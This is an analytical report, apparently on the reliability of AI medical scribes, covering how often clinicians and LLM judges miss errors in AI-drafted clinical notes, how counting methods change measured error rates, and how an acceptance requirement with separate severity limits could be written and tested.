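Biro and colleagues, who tested the two commercial scribes, also studied whether doctors notice errors in AI drafts. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a typo in the name of a medication
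- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis, which can kill a child within days. Danger alone evidently doesn't make an error easy to notice, though four errors are too few to show what does.

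Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Edits to a draft are therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it properly.

Clinicians treating real patients did the same in a trial at a paediatric emergency department, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that the researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents that clinicians assembled from templates or to documents that a language model drafted. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they were much better at removing one type of error than another:

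| Type of error | In the drafts | Removed | Left after review | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |

Wrong expansions and unsupported additions were equally common in the drafts, but wrong expansions were four times as common in the final documents. An audit of the drafts alone would have missed this difference.

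The overall share missed, 20 of 44 or 45%, differs from the share missed for each type. Suppose a new version of the model made 11 unsupported additions and 33 wrong expansions. An audit of the drafts would still find 44 errors, but if the same share of each type were missed as before, 2 additions and 24 expansions would remain, for a total of 26 errors instead of 20.

With only 22 errors of each type, the shares are uncertain. If the errors were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 7% to 39% for additions and about 52% to 87% for expansions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is that a clinician who has just seen the child knows what didn't happen, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical prose. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

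The missed errors seem to have done little damage. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Transcriptionists who edited dictated notes cut the rate of clinically significant errors to about a twelfth. But according to *For the record*, omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to spot.

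Reviewers can also make a draft worse. Song, Park and colleagues tested an AI assistant with six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, reports that the assistant's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. Notes that physicians wrote without AI scored 4.03. Some of what the physicians cut may have been padding. But if a doctor deletes something important, the signed note has an error that the draft didn't, and the formula at the start of this section needs another term for errors that reviewers introduce.

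### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

A hospital can also have a program check each draft before the doctor sees it. The program is usually an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions.

To do this, they needed pairs of notes that differed by exactly one known error. They first looked at clinician-written notes in two public collections, but an automated audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 notes. They therefore had language models list the facts in each transcript, repair the notes to match, and then make flawed copies. The main evaluation used 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

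The researchers then measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the clean one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would get 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The weakest design was therefore no better than guessing at detecting a missing fact, even though it had scored both versions of the note.

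In practice, a judge is given one note, with no clean copy to compare it with. One judge design flagged 40% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 32% of the clean ones. Another rarely flagged clean notes but found only 1% of the omissions. Rewording the instructions, asking the same question eight times and using a program to improve the prompt mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, without making them usefully better at telling flawed notes from clean ones.

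According to Fox and colleagues, omissions are harder for the judge to notice because they leave no sentence in the note to check. If a note describes an invented examination, the judge can search the transcript for support, but if it leaves out an allergy, nothing in the note prompts the judge to search.

Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the message study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is limited, because a physician can recognise an unmentioned emergency from the symptoms in a patient's message, while a doctor proofreading a note has to remember that the patient mentioned penicillin.

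The results for omissions also depend on the model. Most come from a single GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off to save time and money. With reasoning on, one judge design's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but detection of added and altered content also improved, so the gap remained. A Gemini model did better with an ordinary prompt, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean ones, but it was still much better at finding additions and alterations.

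### Checking one fact at a time

The remedy that worked best was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions about facts that should be present. Fox and colleagues built a checker that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remain for a typical consultation.
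3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This fact-by-fact checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It found 40% of the omissions graded critical in the benchmark, and each flag named the missing fact. The researchers also tested a single prompt that has one model, with reasoning turned on, list the facts and check them in the same call. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 59% of those with a critical one, along with 6.2% of clean notes. It cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45, but it output only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the whole note to find the problem.

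The last step of the fact-by-fact checker matters because averaging the verdicts would hide a missing fact. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the percentage. On average, the clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and the notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a smaller test, Fox and colleagues applied both methods to the same verdicts and held false alarms at 2.1%. A threshold on the average found 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6%.

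Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms if most notes are clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The fact-by-fact checker would flag about 25 of those and 24 clean notes, so roughly half its flags would be right. The single prompt would flag 37 of the notes with omissions and 56 clean ones. Either would leave most of the omissions for the doctor to find, and anyone who used the flags to estimate an error rate would have to correct for both missed omissions and false alarms.

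Both methods nearly always missed the error when a fact removed from one part of the note still appeared elsewhere in it. The fact-by-fact checker flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. Some of these notes may be harmless, because a doctor who reads to the end will find the fact. But a colleague who looks under "Allergies" could easily miss an allergy that appears only in the closing paragraph.

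The thresholds also didn't carry over to real scribes. On 261 notes from three commercial products, the fact-by-fact checker flagged 22.4% of the notes in which earlier checks had confirmed no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. These are upper limits on the false-alarm rates, because some of those notes probably had omissions that the earlier checks missed. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the real notes, the prompt found 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

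A checker that looks for missing facts is also poor at detecting invented ones, since an invented examination doesn't remove anything from the list. Measured by the share of facts present, the fact-by-fact checker scored 0.66 on added or altered content, lower than all eight ordinary designs. A hospital that used it would need a second judge to detect hallucinations. Fox works for Composo, which uses an LLM judge in its evaluation service, and that judge was one of the ordinary ones tested.

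### Rating the sample note

How detectable an error is depends on who is looking and what they can compare the note with. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above:

| Error | Severity | Doctor who made the call | LLM judge with the transcript | Later reader with only the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, missing penicillin allergy | Critical | Hard | Hard with an open question, less so with a list of facts | Nearly impossible |
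| E2, examination that never took place | Moderate to high | Easy | Easy | Possible if the note mentions the telephone |
| E3, wrong date for "yesterday" | Low for a cold, critical for an overdose | Hard | Easy if the judge knows the date of the call | Nearly impossible |
| E4, misspelled clinic name | Negligible | Easy | Hard if the transcript has the same misspelling | Easy for anyone who knows the clinic |

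E1 is hard for the doctor to notice because nothing in the note reminds them of the allergy, and it is also hard for an ordinary judge to notice. Fox and colleagues describe a note that lacked an allergy to clindamycin, another antibiotic. The best of the eight designs didn't flag the note in any of three attempts. The fact-by-fact checker identified the missing allergy, and a physician who didn't know which system had produced which finding agreed.

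The doctor should notice E2 easily, since nobody can listen to a patient's lungs over the telephone. In the paediatric trial, clinicians removed 18 of 22 similar unsupported additions. The error is still worth testing for, because two of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited recorded examinations in telephone consultations.

E3 is more like a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The scribe has replaced something the patient said with something more specific and equally plausible, and the doctor has to work out the date to notice the error. E4 is probably easy to spot because the doctor sees the clinic's name every day. Other spelling mistakes can be harder to spot, and most of the physicians in the message study missed the typo in the drug name.

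If the patient has a cold, the errors rank E1, E2, E3, E4 from most to least severe, but E1, E3, E2, E4 from hardest to easiest for the doctor to notice. If errors like E2 and E3 each occurred in 3% of drafts, and doctors missed them as often as clinicians in the trial missed unsupported additions and wrong expansions respectively, about one signed note in 180 would contain an invented examination and about one in 46 a wrong date. If the patient has taken an overdose, the wrong date in E3 becomes as severe an error as E1, but it is still just as hard to notice.

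### Should a requirement give credit for human review?

There is a good case for taking the doctor's review into account when setting a requirement for scribes. Other clinicians act on the signed note, and the British exemption for scribes already depends on a clinician's review. Without review in the requirement, an invented examination that nearly every doctor deletes would count as much as an equally severe error that nearly every doctor overlooks. A scribe might also fail the requirement although its drafts, once corrected, are better than the notes doctors write unaided.

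The share of errors that doctors miss depends on the scribe, but also on how busy the doctor is and how long ago the consultation was. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor with 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing, and few clinics allow for that. If a supplier measured its scribe's error rate after careful review in a quiet office, the result would reflect how well those reviewers worked.

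Doctors may also pay less attention as the scribe improves. In the message study, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers, quoted in Medical Economics, suggested that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, since "automation complacency increases with reliability". The study didn't test this directly, because every physician saw the same mix of 14 sound drafts and 4 flawed ones. But the effect could cancel out an improvement in the scribe. Suppose a scribe omits allergies from 4% of drafts and doctors miss 30% of the omissions, which leaves 1.2% of signed notes without an allergy. If a new version halves the omissions to 2%, but doctors now see so few that they miss 60% of them, the figure is still 1.2%.

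A more reliable scribe can still improve signed notes, even if doctors check its drafts less carefully. Unless reviewers introduce errors of their own, signed notes can't have a higher error rate than the drafts. Once the scribe omits allergies from fewer than 1.2% of drafts, signed notes must therefore omit them less often than they did originally, even if nobody checks the drafts. The supplier controls only the error rate in the drafts.

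A limit on critical errors should therefore apply to the draft, with no credit for errors that review might catch. This matters most for omissions such as E1, which both doctors and ordinary LLM judges find hard to notice. For less serious errors, a hospital could reasonably give credit for review if it measures the share missed for each type of error. Counting edits doesn't measure this, since clinicians in the paediatric trial edited most of the drafts and still left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions. The hospital has to compare both the draft and the signed note with the recording, and repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model. Missing allergies may be too rare for this to produce a usable figure. If so, the hospital could plant such omissions in simulated drafts, as Biro and colleagues did with their four errors, and count how many its own doctors find.

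## How much of a measured error rate comes from the way errors are counted?

Anyone who compares a draft with a recording has to decide which differences count as errors, and that decision can change the measured rate severalfold for the same notes. *One note in three*, a census of errors by three commercial scribes, provides the best evidence because it also measured how much its own counting method contributed to the result.

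### A census of three scribes

The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through all three scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary care doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to US clinics, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. The count had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
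2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate.
4. A candidate counted if both models upheld it. If they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication lists. In another 42, a scribe had recorded a physical examination for a remote consultation, and in 44 a scribe had turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date.

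These totals also depend on choices that have little to do with how well the scribes wrote. The twelve searches often found the same mistake more than once. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately changed course, and the note said the splint had been applied. The searches produced eleven findings from that consultation, which amount to about two errors. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the 618 findings formed about 265 groups, while grouping them by similar descriptions gave 352 to 529. The notes therefore average 1.09 findings each, but perhaps only 0.47 errors.

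None of the scribes had a patient record to draw on, and a record might have prevented the invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. One scribe wrote two versions of each note and had the lowest rate, 21.3%, against 40.4% and 42.3% for the others. Weighting the three scribes equally would raise the average to 34.7%.

### Checks by two clinicians

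Fox, the lead author and a physician, judged 21 of the findings, mixed with 9 candidates that the models had rejected, with nothing in the material to show which were which. Fox upheld 20 of the 21. An independent clinician then judged a fresh sample and upheld all 12 findings. Few of the 618 findings are likely to be false alarms, but the samples were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the share upheld go as low as 77% and 76%.

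The two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. In total they accepted 45 of 46 items, so they may tend to accept whatever a checker flags. The researchers had not planted any false errors to test this.

Fox's employer, Composo, benefits if buyers worry about how scribes are evaluated. The researchers used none of Composo's products in the census, and they published their prompts and the models' verdicts. Others can repeat the method on new notes, but they can't recheck the rates for the three scribes, because the researchers withheld the notes and the scribes' names.

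### Changing only the instruction

For their main experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They changed only the review instruction and its closing question. The strict instruction, taken from the census, was to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. It excluded paraphrases, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and clinically immaterial differences. The lenient instruction used the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" and let the model count errors that were minor, arguable or a matter of documentation practice.

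| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contained an error, depending on the standard used. The lenient review upheld every candidate error that Claude had upheld under the strict instruction, plus 902 more.

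When the full panel reviewed candidate errors in which a fact was under the wrong heading, it upheld 4.3% under strict instructions and 88.5% under lenient ones. Both results could be correct applications of the instructions, because the criteria differ and a misplaced fact is usually worth moving but seldom dangerous. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the model was unreliable.

The gap between the two strict reviewers is more troubling for anyone writing a requirement, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had the same instruction, notes and transcripts, yet GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes. If a contract used this instruction and allowed errors in up to 40% of notes, the same notes would pass with Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer and fail with GPT-5.5. A counting method therefore includes the reviewer as well as the written criteria, and a change of reviewer can affect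 the measured error rate as much as a large difference between scribes.

The review standard also affects comparisons between scribes. Under strict review, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under lenient review, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worse scribes swapped ranks.

Even this experiment tested only part of the counting method. All the reviewers worked from the same list of candidates, so no count included errors that the twelve searches had missed. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude had discarded as unimportant.

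### What clinicians mean by an error

The clinicians probably accepted candidates that the models had rejected because they were applying a different standard. The models had rated all 13 candidates as important but rejected them on grounds that the strict instruction allowed, such as documentation convention. The researchers asked the clinicians only whether each was a genuine documentation failure. In one case, the clinician in the consultation had described the kind of rash that can indicate meningitis, and the note read as if the patient had that rash.

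Fox gave very different answers in a separate session, where the question was whether the study should have counted ten omissions that the models had rejected. Fox called eight of them fair rejections and abstained on the other two. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the samples differed and most of the ten items came with only part of the note. But it shows that whether a clinician calls something an error depends on the question asked.

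Calling something an error involves several judgements. Two reviewers can agree that a note differs from the transcript but disagree about whether the writer was entitled to make the change, or whether it matters enough to report. Asking more clinicians doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. In a study that *One note in three* cites, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

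Reviewers also need a rule about where a fact has to appear. When a model re-examined 40 omissions the panel had rejected, it found the fact elsewhere in the note in ten cases. A scheme that requires each fact to appear under its proper heading could have counted some of those ten as omissions.

### Inference or invention?

Companies that sell documentation software have found similar effects. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, used an LLM judge to check AI-written notes from 100 consultations. When the judge counted as a hallucination anything the speakers had not explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inferences and could consult medical reference data, the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

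Many of the literal judge's objections were plainly wrong. For example, it flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the drug's brand name, Zestril. But the permissive judge accepted a possible specialist referral that the doctor had never mentioned, because guidelines recommend one if symptoms persist.

The paper's example note shows how easily an inference can become a fabrication. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs per day, and he never said how much he smoked. The permissive judge's average is close to the annotators', but the judge and the annotators could have flagged different statements.

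*One note in three* describes another vendor's study in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help flagged errors in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms, or the clinicians may have missed most of the faulty notes. The second explanation is plausible, since physicians in the message study overlooked about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, but the two percentages alone can't show which is right.

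### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions make up 23.1% of all errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Biro and colleagues found 54% for one scribe and 83% for the other. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, found an average of 76.3% across five scribes. Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

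The difference in error rates comes partly from how reviewers look for errors. Anderson and colleagues compared each note with a list of key facts that two experts had compiled for the case, and counted an average of 16.4 errors per note. Biro's residents read the drafts and flagged what they noticed, finding 2.9 per note. The scribes and consultations also differed, but a reviewer with a list of dozens of expected facts has many more chances to notice an omission.

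The census also searched hard for omissions, but the panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from that search, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes judgement, and the strict instruction told the models to refute a candidate when in doubt. If they had upheld those omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have made up about 44% of the findings.

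Counting methods don't explain all the differences between measured error rates, however. Biro's two scribes differed by 29 percentage points, although the same team assessed both with the same scripts. Results can also be close when studies use the same unit. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the Davis pilot, found an omission in 18% of notes, and the census found one in 15.4%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two methods had little else in common.

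### Do graders agree about severity?

A requirement that sets stricter limits for worse errors depends on severity grades as well as counts. Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric with three grades, which the census also uses:

- Critical: the error could plausibly change what a clinician does, delay or misdirect care, or create a safety risk.
- Supporting: the error makes the note less complete, clear or defensible, but is unlikely to change what happens next.
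- Peripheral: the error has no plausible clinical consequence.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. The rubric's examples settle some of the sample note's grades. A missing drug allergy is critical, so E1 is critical. An invented examination in a remote consultation is also critical, so E2 is critical whatever the examination supposedly found. The wrong date in E3 would probably be graded supporting for a cold and critical for an overdose, and the misspelled clinic name in E4 would be peripheral.

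To test whether such a rubric helps, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Without a rubric, two generations of the same model family graded 171 details and reached a kappa of 0.18. They gave the same grade 66% of the time, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. With the rubric, two models from different families graded 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.66.

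The two comparisons used different items and different pairs of models, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. In a test designed more like the first one, agreement between models using the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement. The rubric also changed the grades. One model family graded 64% of a set of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Better agreement doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

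The two clinicians graded 32 of the census findings they had upheld. They matched the rubric grades exactly in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away. Someone who simply called every finding critical would have matched about as many, because 77% of all the graded findings were critical and only one was peripheral. Where the clinicians disagreed with the rubric, Fox graded higher in all four cases and the independent clinician graded lower in all three.

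A harder test used 20 facts covering all three grades. Fox matched 14 of them, with a kappa of 0.63, but Fox had written the rubric.

The same grader can rate the same errors differently when the wording of the scale changes. Claude Opus 5 rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important when it reviewed them for the panel, but graded 12 as critical under the rubric. Reported agreement can also depend on how agreement is defined. Anderson and colleagues report 98.1% agreement on potential harm, but they counted two scores on a scale from 0 to 4 as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point.

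### Doctors' notes as an answer key

Some evaluations compare the AI scribe's note with one that a clinician wrote for the same consultation, rather than with the transcript. This is risky, because all 98 clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited differed materially from their transcripts. A difference was material if it could change the patient's care or how a reader understands the case. The 53 UK notes averaged 10.7 such differences each and the 45 US notes averaged 7.1, most commonly a missing fact. If a clinician's note left out a penicillin allergy, a scribe that also omitted it would appear correct, while a scribe that recorded it would appear to have invented it.

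The figure of 98 out of 98 needs some caution because a single model did the audit under strict criteria. The UK notes are also brief by design, so their writers probably left out some of the missing facts deliberately. A panel tried to refute the differences in the scribes' notes, but none did so for the doctors' notes, so the rates of 31.3% for scribes and 100% for doctors don't show that scribes write better notes.

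A fair comparison of an AI scribe's notes with physicians' notes has to count errors the same way in both. One vendor used a single yes-or-no question for both and, according to *One note in three*, found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

### Publish the method or agree on one?

*One note in three* concludes that no standard is more correct than the others, and that an error rate is meaningful only when reported with the method that produced it. Vachhani and colleagues argue instead that notes should be judged by a standard that accepts clinical inference. Neither Biro and colleagues nor Anderson and colleagues endorse that standard, but both groups want evaluators to adopt a common method.

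There is a strong case for publishing how errors were counted, because the data cannot show which standard is correct. An editor who wants tidy records and a safety officer who wants to prevent injuries can count different errors in the same note, and both can be right. Publishing the method also reveals choices that are not visible in a headline figure. For example, one vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

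But a hospital can't compare two suppliers that counted errors differently, even if both publish their methods. No conversion factor is reliable, because moving from the strict to the lenient standard raised the three scribes' rates by very different proportions. A supplier could also try several defensible methods and publish the one that gives the lowest rate.

A hospital with a particular use in mind can rule out some standards. One that wants to protect patients has no reason to penalise a scribe for writing "lisinopril" instead of "Zestril". It also shouldn't automatically choose the strictest reviewer. The census's strict instruction led the models to reject many omissions, and a missing allergy is one of the most dangerous errors a scribe can make. For a reliability requirement, it is therefore better to agree on one standard before testing begins and publish it with the results.

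Hospitals and patients need a say in that agreement, since suppliers benefit from a permissive standard. The agreement also has to cover more than a formula. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* defines a preference rate as the number of AI summaries that reviewers preferred divided by the number of comparisons. A similar formula for errors would specify the denominator but not what counts as an error.

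Agreeing on the wording isn't enough either, as the two strict reviewers showed. The parties also have to specify who or what reviews the notes, how the reviewer searches for errors, and which source the reviewer checks the notes against. They have to set the permitted rate for that method, because a limit that is demanding under lenient review could be impossible to meet under strict review. If the reviewing model changes, the hospital should have the old and new versions review the same notes before it attributes a change in the error rate to the scribe.

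## How can the requirement be written, and how much testing shows it is met?

Once a hospital and a supplier have agreed how to count errors, they have to agree how many to allow and how many notes someone must check before the scribe passes. Factories and software companies faced similar questions decades ago, and both came to treat errors of different severity separately.

### Precedents for separate limits

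A buyer of shells or telephones can't test every one, so inspectors use acceptance sampling: they examine a sample from each batch and accept or reject the batch on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sorts defects into three classes. A critical defect would endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or would probably stop a major item such as an aircraft from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable, while a minor defect isn't likely to do either.

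The international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), labels the classes A, B and C. The buyer can set a separate "acceptance quality limit" for each class, which is the worst average defect rate the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of batches. Inspectors generally draw one sample and apply a different maximum to each class, and the batch fails if any maximum is exceeded. For example, a buyer might accept a batch if a sample of 200 items has no critical defects, at most 5 major ones and at most 14 minor ones.

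Buyers can also have inspectors check every item for critical defects, and can refuse the whole batch if they find one. The current edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) still has clauses on defect classes and critical defects.

In software, the best-known precedent is the work of John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, require three decisions before testing starts: what counts as a significant failure, how often users will make each kind of demand, and what failure rate the tests must demonstrate, with what confidence. Since some failures matter more than others, the team defines severity classes, and after release the supplier divides the overall failure rate among them. Course slides from RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, reproduce Musa's suggested limits:

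| Impact of one failure | Maximum failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, or more than $1 billion | 1 in a billion | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 1 in a million | 114 years |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 100 hours |
| $10 | 1 in 10 | 10 hours |
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |

In every row, the cost multiplied by the rate is about a dollar an hour. Musa's limits therefore imply weights, like Dodge's demerits, but a team that enforces each limit separately uses these weights only to set the limits.

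### What a single weighted limit lets through

The Davis pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, also calculated a weighted score for each note. A note starts with one point for each of four types of error and loses 0.2 points for each grade of severity. A note with one error of the worst grade, 5, scores 3.0 out of 4. A note with three different types of error, all of grade 2, scores lower, at 2.8, although none of the three is serious.

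Physicians gave 19 of the 356 notes an error grade of 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3. A hospital with a pass mark of 3 would have accepted at least 8 notes with a potentially serious error.

Testing a weighted limit takes fewer notes than testing separate limits, because minor errors are common. Separate limits also create a sharp boundary between grades, since an error graded just below critical falls under a much looser limit. Each added limit also makes a good scribe more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three limits, and the results are independent, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

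The patient is no less protected, because a scribe whose errors exceed one limit still has to pass that part of the test. The extra burden falls on the supplier and the testers. That seems justified, because it avoids a score whose weights can decide which scribe wins and which lets a supplier offset missing allergies with better spelling.

### A specimen requirement

The following requirement is for a scribe in general practice. Its limits are examples, and a hospital would have to decide what risk it can accept.

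1. Use: The scribe drafts notes of consultations with adults, in English, in person or by telephone. The requirement covers use of the notes by the doctor and by clinicians who later treat the patient. It doesn't cover use by insurers or courts.
2. Mix of cases: The test recordings match the consultations, accents and recording conditions in the practices that will use the scribe. The supplier has not seen them. No clinician contributes more than ten.
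3. Unit: The unit is one note. Each note counts at most once towards each limit, however many errors it contains.
4. Severity: Reviewers assume that nobody notices the error and that a clinician relies on the note, and they grade the harm they would expect.
   - Critical: death or serious injury. Examples are a missing drug allergy, a dangerous dose, a wrong time for an overdose, and an invented finding that rules out a dangerous condition.
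   - Major: a worse decision or a delay in care, without serious injury. Examples are a missing follow-up appointment and any other invented examination.
   - Minor: any other error, such as a wrong start date for a cold or a misspelled clinic name.
5. Reference standard: Reviewers check the note against the recording, the date of the consultation, and the practice's list of names and addresses.
6. Counting method: Two clinicians list the important facts in the recording before they see the note. They then look for each fact in the note and check every sentence of the note against the recording. A third clinician settles disagreements. Programs may suggest errors, but clinicians decide. The testers publish the instructions and how often the clinicians agreed.
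7. Stage: The limits apply to the draft, before anyone edits it.
8. Limits: The test must show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes have a critical error, fewer than 1 in 50 have a major or critical error, and fewer than 1 in 5 have any error. The scribe passes if at most one of 4,750 notes has a critical error and if, in a random 1,000 of them, at most 12 have a major or critical error and at most 178 have any error.
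9. Repeated runs: Only the scribe's first draft of each recording counts towards these limits. The scribe also drafts five notes from each of 300 further recordings in which the patient mentions a drug allergy. None of these 1,500 drafts may omit the allergy or get it wrong.
10. Retesting: The scribe takes the full test again, on new recordings, after any change to its model or instructions or to the use in clause 1. After release, clinicians audit 100 random drafts a month. Two notes with critical errors among any 300 consecutive audited notes also trigger a full retest.

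The mix of cases follows Musa's practice of testing functions in proportion to their use. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service, where 85 of 500 test cases (17%) were for processing fax calls. Musa also adjusted the mix for critical functions, which is why there are extra allergy recordings. If patients mention a drug allergy in one consultation in ten, a scribe that drops one in a hundred of those allergies would add only one faulty note per 1,000. About 900 of those 1,000 notes would not test how it handles allergies.

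Counting faulty notes also avoids arguments over how many errors to count for a single mistake. Under ISO's rules, when defects in an item could share a cause, inspectors count one defective item rather than each defect. If a scribe mishears a drug's name and repeats it four times in a note, that counts as one faulty note.

ISO puts an item in class B only if it has no class A defect, so a scribe's class B rate would improve if one of its major errors became critical. The specimen departs from ISO in this one respect, setting a limit for "major or critical" errors so that a worse error can't improve the rate.

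The counting method relies on clinicians partly because LLM judges can disagree widely. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models judge whether chatbots' medical answers recommended home care, a visit to a clinician, or tests and specialists. The average kappa was 0.118, barely better than chance. Larger models may agree more, but the researchers' advice to use several judges and publish their agreement is easy to follow and applies equally well to clinicians.

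A supplier shouldn't use a permitted error rate to excuse an error it knows how to prevent. ISO similarly warns that its own limits do not give a supplier "the right knowingly to supply any nonconforming item".

### Grading the sample note under the specimen

Suppose that the invented examination in E2 records only that the patient looked well. It is then a major error, and the different versions of the note count as follows:

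| Version of the note | Critical | Major or critical | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allergy restored, date concerns an overdose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allergy restored, date concerns a cold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the clinic's name misspelled | No | No | Yes |

The original note counts as the only critical fault the scribe is allowed in 4,750 notes, and would still count if E2, E3 and E4 were corrected. If E2 instead recorded clear lungs for a patient with possible pneumonia, the note would still have a critical error after the supplier fixed the allergy error.

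### How many notes must pass?

If a fraction p of notes have a critical error and the notes are independent, the chance that n in a row have none is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the testers need enough clean notes that a scribe with rate p would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

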